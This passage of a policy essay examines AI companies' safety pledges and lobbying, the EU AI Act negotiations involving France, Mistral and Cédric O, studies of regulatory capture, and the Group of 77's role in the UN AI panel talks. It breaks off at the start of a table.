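The last situation is the most dangerous for everyone else. Anthropic argues that a pause in that situation would do little good, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful companies would lose their chance to do safety research. An executive made the same point to *Time*, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

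This argument could be right, but the first of the three reasons supports it only weakly, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be cautious. Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The third reason is stronger. Anthropic also points out that it could have technically kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely, but chose to change it openly.

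Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before the promise had forced it to stop. A commitment that its maker can cancel when it starts to look burdensome is much weaker evidence of motive than one an outsider can enforce. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and nobody else has a vote. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments.

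It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. It does allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic explained its change publicly and at length.

Other companies made the same retreat with less publicity. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. Its reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. Mistral had no published framework and no pledge to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Mistral told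 Axios that the institute's grading penalises open models, which outsiders can examine. Neither point affects the finding about pause pledges, since the companies' old and new policies are public.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. Each wanted several leading companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first. A company that cared only about its market share could also accept such a pause, because it would not fall behind its competitors.

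In September Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, whatever other companies did, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but did not explicitly commit his company. If evaluators with that much access are allowed to publish what they find, they could embarrass the companies, which makes this promise riskier for them than a conditional pause.

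### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They wrote that the company warns of AI that improves itself and escapes control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

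The signatories disagree about much else. Nate Soares, who heads an institute that fears human extinction from AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. A shared ideology is therefore unlikely to explain the charge, though a shared interest could. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, both have business reasons to want Anthropic's reputation lowered. Max Tegmark, another signatory, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first among the nine companies. That ranking is compatible with the charge, because Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

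The record supports the signatories' charge that pledges were weakened, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and defended on its website. The company's own words also support the charge of racing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic, in its share-sale filing, told investors of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic presented this to investors as an advantage but has described much the same process as a danger in public warnings, though both descriptions can be true.

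The signatories have less evidence on lobbying. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that released the statement, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic objected to a Californian bill in 2024 and helped shape the final version, but it lists no Anthropic position on the New York law. Companies often call such changes improvements, so this record does not establish whether Anthropic tried to weaken the bills.

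*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The company had responded to similar criticism in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (City AM) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and reported the spokesperson's claim that it had always been open about the risks. The scoring studies support the comparison with other companies, but the comparison doesn't address the objection from Coxon, who had worked at both companies and thought neither was acting responsibly.

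According to Mint, the share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Investors can now cite an exact sum for what they gained, but nobody has a comparable figure for humanity.

### Laws and elections

The companies' interests can also differ from the public's on binding rules. The table shows their positions, as recorded by the Future of Life Institute, on three state bills and on proposals for federal law to override state AI laws.

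| Company | California SB 1047 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Overriding state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Objected, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Wanted federal leadership |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade group opposed | Supported |
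| xAI | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

SB 1047 would have required outside evaluations and incident reports. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta already had. Anthropic warmly supported SB 53, which therefore required it to change little, but it supported the more demanding SB 1047 late and with reservations. OpenAI took no public stance on SB 53 but urged California's governor to align the state with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in their own names, but the opposition recorded for them on SB 315 came from a trade association to which both belong.

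The companies and their leaders also put money into the November 2026 elections. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a group called Leading the Future. It had raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026 on candidates from both parties who favour a single national framework. It campaigns against "burdensome regulation", a term it applies to safety tests before release and liability for harm. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund any such group. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates, also from both parties.

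The Future of Life Institute took these sums from press reports, and they stop six months before the vote, so the final totals were probably higher. In these figures, the money for lighter rules was about six times Anthropic's gift. Neither sum shows much about motive. Anthropic's $20 million is a four-thousandth of what it raised from its share sale, and a company known for safety can gain when the law requires safety from everyone. Brockman's group could sincerely believe that differing state rules would slow useful products. The groups differ in what they want the law to require. On liability and testing before release, the rules that Leading the Future opposes would protect outsiders by placing burdens on developers.

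### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic gave up a contract with the American defence department rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, objecting to autonomous weapons and to surveillance inside the United States. In June President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, and in November Anthropic was still fighting the White House in court over the restrictions. This is the costliest act of restraint by any of the companies here, and a company interested only in revenue would probably have given way.

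A limit on domestic surveillance protects people in the United States but not the other 95% of humanity. Journalists later asked Amodei about an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children and in which Claude may have played a part. He said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The company says it works for humanity, which includes the people living near the target, but they had no say in where it drew those lines.

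In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to weaknesses they had discovered in cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They gave up the scientific credit that publishing at once would have brought, though a leak that emptied bank accounts would have hurt them far more. Nearly everyone who uses a phone or a bank benefits if criminals don't learn of the weaknesses. But the companies had told the American government, and people in other countries rely on the same cryptography. Their governments have reason to ask when they will learn of the flaws, and whether American intelligence agencies can use them in the meantime.

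### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic defends its strategy by arguing that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part. By staying among the leaders, such a company can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are affordable and be heard when governments write rules. On this view, Anthropic serves humanity best by building the systems it warns about.

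A careful AI company reduces the risk of catastrophe by staying in the race only if its influence on competitors outweighs any danger it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if only careless companies compete and 5% if all of them adopt the careful company's methods. If the company stays and has a 50% chance of persuading the others, the risk falls to 7.5%. But another strong competitor may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. If that raises the risk by a third, 7.5% becomes 10% and the benefit is gone.

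Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's example persuades others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. OpenAI immediately matched Amodei's offer to outside evaluators. But companies can just as easily copy a competitor that weakens its commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that several frameworks now measure risk against what competitors do, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

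The case for a careful company's presence also requires that it be much more careful than the rest. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. The case for Anthropic's presence is therefore stronger if a company like xAI would take its place than if OpenAI or Google DeepMind would.

There is less evidence on the other effect, the speed of the race. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added, which suggests that the company is moving quickly, but nobody can observe how fast its competitors would have moved without Anthropic. The company's own staff have drawn different conclusions. Coxon resigned because he thought its leaders were "locked in a race to get there first". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, stayed because he hoped his research would make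 extinction less likely. He still said that developers persist because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that their rivals are less responsible, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

Every company can hold that belief about the others, and they cannot all be right. Staying at the frontier also does not show whether a company wants influence or profit, since it would stay for either. Anthropic's promise to slow down when it has a clear lead is more revealing, because a company that wanted only profit would use the lead to pull further ahead. But outsiders will find it hard to hold Anthropic to that promise, because the company itself decides whether it has such a lead.

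## France, Mistral and Europe's start-ups

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy delayed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, saying they were protecting Europe's AI companies. They objected to binding rules for general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which a developer trains and other firms adapt to many tasks. In France the most obvious beneficiary was Mistral, a Paris start-up less than seven months old. But far more European start-ups buy such models than build them, and the buyers want different rules from the builders.

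### How the three governments intervened

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed regulating AI by its use, with heavy duties for software that chooses job applicants and few for most other software. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit, because people could use the same model for almost anything. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argued that a law based on fixed uses was too static for models whose uses developers could not foresee. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put obligations on the developers of such models.

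That autumn Spain, which chaired the member governments' talks, proposed stricter requirements for more powerful models. The negotiations stalled on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). About a week later, the three proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as an alternative in a joint paper, Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. Companies large and small could choose whether to sign a code, which would bind those that did but carry no penalties at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's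 *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

The three countries needed only one more country to block the law. Together they have about 47% of the EU's population, more than enough to deny a law its qualified majority, but EU rules also require a blocking group to include at least four countries.

The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that another meeting on 27 November made no progress. Negotiators agreed on 8 December, after a 37-hour session. The commissioner Thierry Breton also claimed to be helping small firms, calling the law a "launchpad" for European start-ups in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

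The three governments wanted self-regulation, but the Act puts transparency rules on developers of general-purpose models. It adds stricter duties for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take about a month on ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. But the final deal also removed most of the binding obligations the Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying. The group also reports that GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold.

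### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. Eleven months later he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised the start-up on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a May 2026 hearing at which he testified under oath.

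Corporate Europe Observatory reports that after O left office, France's transparency authority barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. It also cites reports that his shares in Mistral earned him €23 million. According to PYMNTS, the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position to weaken the law.

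O also appeared to have changed his mind. As a minister in 2022 he had called for "more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

At the 2026 hearing O insisted that his views had not changed. He said he supported strict rules for risky uses and objected only to rules that depend on a model's power. He compared AI to a hammer, saying that no law regulates hammers but the law forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

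O's account is consistent with his remark in 2022, when the Commission's proposal dealt with uses and ChatGPT did not exist. His dates are less convincing, because he said the rules he opposed had appeared in September 2023, but the Parliament had voted for rules on these models in June. He also said he regretted the recent postponement of the rules for high-risk uses, even though they would burden his new company, which sells AI products for children's education. This is some evidence, though not strong, that he believes his own argument. The Parliament had already backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, so his regret was unlikely to harm his company.

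Mistral had unusual access to officials for a company with 22 employees. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had been able to say something one week and see the head of state announce it the next. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside Meta and Google.

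Germany had its own candidate for a European champion, Aleph Alpha, whose representatives met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications, not the models, which was also the main argument of the joint paper.

This makes it likely that the two companies influenced their governments, but officials also had their own reasons to listen. In April 2023, before those meetings, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press. A minister who wanted to be seen with a national champion would be easier to persuade to protect it.

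### The partnership with Microsoft

In February 2024, shortly before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had warned that the Act could make a "sovereign" European AI industry impossible, so the deal with an American company embarrassed politicians who had repeated the warning.

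The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft and Mistral had already been negotiating while the Act was under discussion. He reported that many people involved in the talks had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making their case for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

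The evidence for that charge is thin. If Mistral shared the American companies' interest, they would have had less need to lobby, with or without an agreement. The deal was announced in February, which does not prove that anyone had planned it by December. But the joint paper's proposal would have affected Europe's smaller firms even without a secret deal. Its voluntary code would have applied to OpenAI and Google on the same terms as to Mistral, so a concession won in the name of European start-ups would also have gone to their largest suppliers.

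Mistral has since grown into a substantial company. Mensch told French deputies in May 2026 that it was worth €12 billion and had 1,000 employees and the largest computing cluster in France, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Its customers include French government bodies and large European companies that might otherwise have had to buy from an American supplier, so protecting Mistral may have benefited some buyers. Nobody can say how much the changes to the Act contributed to its growth, especially since Mensch had called the final text "perfectly manageable".

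### What the smaller firms asked for

Suppose a start-up sells software for choosing job applicants, built on another company's model. Its customers will ask whether the software discriminates, and part of the answer depends on how the model's developer trained and tested it. If the law makes the developer test the model and share the results, the developer pays for the testing once. To use invented numbers, a €1 million test costs €1,000 per customer if the developer has 1,000 business customers. If the law leaves the testing to those business customers, each might have to spend €20,000 examining the model from outside, or €20 million in total, and they would still know less about it than the developer does.

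A small developer with 50 customers would have to recover €20,000 from each for the same test, as much as each would have spent on its own testing. Start-ups that build models therefore have good reason to want the duty lifted, while those that buy from a large developer have good reason to want it kept. A law can satisfy both by exempting small developers but not large ones.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for roughly this. *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?* (Bathke, 2023) reports that the Alliance claims to represent more than 45,000 small and medium-sized firms. Just before the December session, in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the Alliance welcomed lighter treatment for start-ups and medium-sized firms that build models. It wanted large, dominant developers to face binding rules and an assessment by an outside body,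 because they would otherwise push the work of compliance onto the firms that use their models.

| | Joint paper of the three governments | European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers of models | Voluntary code, no penalties at first | Lighter rules | Transparency rules |
| Large developers of models | The same voluntary code | Binding rules and outside assessment | Transparency rules, and stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
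| Firms that build on others' models | Rules based on the use | Rules based on the use, with large developers carrying part of the work | Rules based on the use |

The governments agreed with the Alliance about small developers but not about large ones. The joint paper would have made large developers' duties voluntary, while firms that buy models wanted to keep those duties. The governments wanted to treat all developers alike because, they argued, customers might trust small European developers less if only the big American ones had to follow the code. The Alliance was evidently willing to take that risk.

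After the deal, in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI*, the Alliance welcomed the 10²⁵ threshold, which it thought covered only three American companies, but feared that the number of new regulations could hold back innovation. On large developers, though, the compromise gave the Alliance more of what it wanted than the governments that claimed to be defending small firms would have.

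No single association speaks for all of Europe's small firms. Martin Ragan, whose Slovak start-up Cequence.io uses a foundation model to search contracts, told Bathke that he leaned towards the three governments' position. He feared that while a European company waited for approval of a new model, an American one could copy the idea and reach the market first. An American company would have to follow the same rules to sell in Europe, but it could build a lead at home first.

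Larger associations also appealed to Europe's interests. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement with national technology associations, named the rules for foundation models as one of two remaining problems and noted that only 8% of European companies used AI. Four days later, DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) criticised the same rules on behalf of associations of "European and International companies". These companies have a legitimate interest in the law, but an association that speaks for international technology firms as well as European ones is a poor guide to what a ten-person start-up wants.

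O and Mensch have since said other problems matter more than the AI Act. O told the deputies the first problem for European AI companies is money. Mensch said the main burden is the lack of a single market, because a company has to set up a new legal entity and learn new tax and employment rules in each country.

Mensch thinks regulation favours large firms. Mistral has five people working on compliance with EU rules, including those on data protection, copyright and AI. He called this bearable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting a company. The burden is proportionally heavier for small firms, since five people are 0.5% of Mistral's staff, while a start-up of ten that needed just one would be using a tenth of its staff. But this is a reason to exempt small developers, as the Alliance proposed, not the largest ones.

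O made a similar point about the rules for powerful models, saying they were a problem for small new companies but not for Mistral. Few small companies can afford to train a model above the threshold today. If training becomes easier, as he expects, a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller developers. The Alliance's proposal would have reduced this problem because it counted a model's end users and business customers as well as the computing power used in training.

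### The Code of Practice and the delays

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the AI Act, covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Most of the companies named in press reports were large industrial firms and banks, which buy far more AI than they build.

A week later the Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are following the Act. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond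 the Act.

Mistral thus asked for a pause and accepted the code in the same month. These positions are compatible, because a company may dislike a law and still want an easy way to comply with it. Signing is weak evidence of motive, since the duties would bind developers whether or not they signed, but it suggests that Mistral could tolerate the kind of rules that the French government had opposed on behalf of companies like it.

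In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, in a package to simplify digital law. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, lists the new dates.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
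|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | In force; not postponed |

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The companies that wanted a two-year pause therefore got a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses and no delay for general-purpose models.

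In 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the law regulate applications and leave models to voluntary codes. Almost the reverse has happened, because the rules for models now apply while the main rules for risky applications do not. O regretted this, which was consistent with his earlier position.

The amendment gives small firms some benefits, including simpler technical documentation and lower penalties. A start-up that makes hiring software also has more time to comply, although White & Case warn that the delay does not much reduce the work. The delay hurts people who took no part in the negotiation, such as job applicants, who will wait until the end of 2027 for protection against badly tested software.

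### What studies of corporate capture can show

Critics often describe the history of the AI Act as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets the state to put private interests above the public interest. Two research teams have studied capture in AI policy, and both mention Mistral and O.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. The team drew 25 at random from a collection compiled by experts and chose the other 75, all Reuters stories, from more than 24,000 search results. The stories date from around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team listed 27 patterns of influence, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and officials who move into industry. Two people read each article and marked the patterns they found, and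 the team counted 249 instances.

The most common arguments against regulation in these articles were that it stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it creates red tape (15%). Both resemble the case that the three governments and the open letter made in 2023. Eleven of the Reuters stories contained no pattern of capture.

The number 249 depends heavily on which articles the team chose and how its members read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The experts had collected articles about regulation and attempts to shape the debate, so a high count there is unsurprising. The two readers initially marked exactly the same patterns in 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion. One reader had classified Mistral's partnership with the German defence company Helsing as economic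 coercion of a government, but the team dropped the label because nobody had made a threat.

Some of the 27 patterns, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking existing rules, are also only distantly related to influencing a law. A company that does these things may deserve criticism even if no official changes a decision because of it.

Wei and colleagues used a stricter definition in their 2024 study of American policy. For them, capture requires that industry influence caused an outcome against the public interest. Lobbying that leads to a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law written without industry influence. The team interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, most of them in the United States, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Two of the experts independently brought up O and Mistral.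 Several feared that the law would be too weak, and one described the danger of moving duties from developers to the firms that use their models. But most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

People disagree about what the public interest is, so it is hard to show that an outcome goes against it. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness. Someone who most wants Europe to depend less on American suppliers could count Mistral's growth as a public benefit, while the deleted checks could be a loss to someone who cares most about fundamental rights.

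A count of reported attempts at influence does not show whether any of them succeeded, and it leaves out unreported attempts that may have. Birhane and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether the patterns affected any regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

In the French case there is good circumstantial evidence that companies influenced two governments, and a record of what the Parliament wanted and did not get, but there is no evidence of harm. A researcher could look for it in complaints and court cases about general-purpose models, and ask whether the deleted checks on fundamental rights would probably have caught the problem before release.

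## The Group of 77 in the United Nations talks on AI

Governments join the Group of 77 knowing that its chair will speak for them at the UN, whereas nobody appointed France to speak for Europe's start-ups. The record of the UN's AI talks is also unusually full. The group published its requests, and the UN published drafts of the resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, so anyone can compare the two.

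### Who negotiates and who speaks

The members agree on the group's text by consensus, and the country that chairs the group and reads the text out does not have to negotiate it. Iraq chaired the group in 2025 and read out its statements, while Kenya's diplomats negotiated for the group for eight months. Iraq's delegation acknowledged this in the Group of 77's statement on the adoption of the resolution.

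A spokesman can say only what the members have agreed. In March 2025 Iraq's delegates, speaking for the group, had to tell other governments that it was still discussing how to describe the panel's secretariat. Once the members have agreed on a passage, later chairs can reuse it. In January 2025 the Group of 77 used a sentence of about sixty words on missing digital infrastructure and skills, and it repeated the sentence word for word a year later. This saves small delegations from renegotiating the text, but it also means that governments agreed to some of what the chair reads out long before.

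### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but left their design open. Talks on the design began in January 2025, led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain.

The Group of 77 wanted a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Government representatives would sit in a plenary, member states would elect a bureau to run the work, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the ambassadors' outline, proposed a selection committee instead. In March the Group of 77 strongly rejected this, arguing that a committee was unnecessary if states elected the bureau.

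A plenary would have given Lesotho the same formal standing as the United States. It would also have given governments a way to pressure scientists who reported something embarrassing, and the poorest members would have struggled to staff another UN body. The request therefore served the group's governments more clearly than it served their citizens.

The first full draft gave the group little of this. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the panel and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers. The May draft came much closer by proposing a "Plenary on AI", which was dropped three weeks later. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the plenary would have met twice a year, commented on the panel's work and elected half of the 20-person committee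 that chose the panel's members.

| Subject | The group's request | Successive drafts | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the panel | Plenary of governments and an elected bureau | Plenary in the May draft, gone on 4 June | Secretary-General proposes 40 experts, Assembly appoints them |
| Regional balance | Fair representation at every level | Stronger wording from 24 June | One co-chair from a developing country; at most two members of one nationality or affiliation |
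| Capacity-building | A main task, with fellowships or training | Two words on 4 June, a separate paragraph on 24 June | UN agencies may help, within their own resources |
| Result of the Dialogue | Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | A resolution on 24 June, a declaration on 17 July | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Meeting place | No yearly move | Alternating cities from 24 June | Geneva and New York in turn |
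| Funding | Openness about who pays | Public disclosure of gifts from 24 June | Existing resources and voluntary gifts, made public |

The group's influence shows most clearly in the wording on capacity-building. In the draft that the United Nations issued on 4 June, the Dialogue's list of topics included only the words "capacity gaps" on this subject. Delegates discussed that draft on 11 June. The next version, issued on 24 June, expanded the topic to include help with high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries, and it included a paragraph on what UN agencies should contribute. Iraq's delegation later named capacity-building as the first of the priorities on which the group would not compromise.

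The group's pressure probably mattered, since the earlier text had almost dropped the group's main request. But the drafts do not record who proposed each change, and rich countries favour training too. The concession also required no promises from donors, because agencies would work within their existing budgets.

By mid-July the ambassadors thought they had a final text. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated it on 17 July under a "silence procedure", meaning it would stand unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The text changed again before August, so a government probably did object.

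The final resolution restored a promise, dropped from the July draft, that the Secretary-General would consider candidates nominated by member states. Iraq's delegation had listed a say in nominations among the group's priorities. But the resolution also weakened the planned result of the talks. An earlier draft had provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls a contentious point. The July draft had provided for a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments on "common understandings". The group may have accepted a weaker outcome in exchange for a role in nominations, but nobody has published an account of those weeks that would confirm this.

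The limit to non-military matters became firmer from draft to draft. The Compact had already confined its own commitments to the non-military domain, and the 4 June draft only mentioned this. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists an explicit exclusion of military uses among the changes of 24 June, and the final text applies the limit to all activities of the panel and the Dialogue. It is unclear who asked for the firmer limit. The group's published statements from the negotiations do not ask for it, although it is consistent with the group's wish to keep both bodies focused on sustainable development.

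Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in June 2026 that under this limit the panel left out military applications but covered cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists. He said it covered them because the skills that let an AI system write and check software also help it find weaknesses. A small state that fears a neighbour's AI-guided weapons will therefore get no assessment of them from the panel.

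### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for one when the Secretary-General put forward his 40 names. On 12 February 2026 governments approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, 2026). Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports that the American delegation strongly objected to the panel's creation.

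Uruguay, speaking for the group, had told the Assembly that the group supported the list and regretted the call for a vote. Minutes later, Paraguay and Tunisia, both members of the group, departed from that position in the vote. The chair's mandate to speak for the members does not extend to how they vote.

Many other members did not vote. The group has about 134 members, and the 117 countries that voted in favour included Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Philippine Inquirer, so more than 15 of the group's members must have been absent or silent. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because they may have had nobody free to attend, but it shows that the group cannot deliver all its members' votes even on a list it supports.

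The panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that its 40 members came from 33 countries, including Burkina Faso, Chile and Uganda. According to Guterres (2026), *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General chose. So the Group of 77 got the regional balance it wanted, but governments had much less control over the selection than it had sought.

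### What Uruguay asked for in Geneva

At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Uruguay presented four requests. The first was to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation. The Group of 77 wanted this to go beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations. This would require more than the places on short courses that China has mostly offered so far.

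The second request was for money through "innovative voluntary financing options", which would let governments and companies choose whether to give. In January the Group of 77 had been more specific, asking for finance and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". The July text names no donors. It mentions South-South cooperation, which is help between developing countries, but does not assign any of the cost to the group's richer members.

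The group also wanted the Dialogue to help countries find partners and expertise as well as exchange views. Its last request was for coherence within the UN, where the panel would supply evidence, member states would give political direction, and UN agencies would turn both into projects. None of this would require a government to change its policy on AI.

About 50 of the statement's roughly 1,400 words are about safety. Uruguay's delegates did not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of control over AI systems or any duties for the companies that build them.

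The July statement omits several subjects that the Group of 77 had asked the organisers to make room for in April: AI's effect on jobs, the accountability of technology companies, a proposed Global Fund on AI, and "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority. A speech can have room for fewer topics than an agenda, so the drafters had to choose, and the omissions need not reflect a change of mind.

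### What members asked for in their own names

Several members set out their own priorities on 19 June, when the panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly in New York. The table compares each country's points with the joint statement of July, using an automatic transcript of the briefing, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

| Member | What it asked for itself | Joint statement in July |
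|---|---|---|
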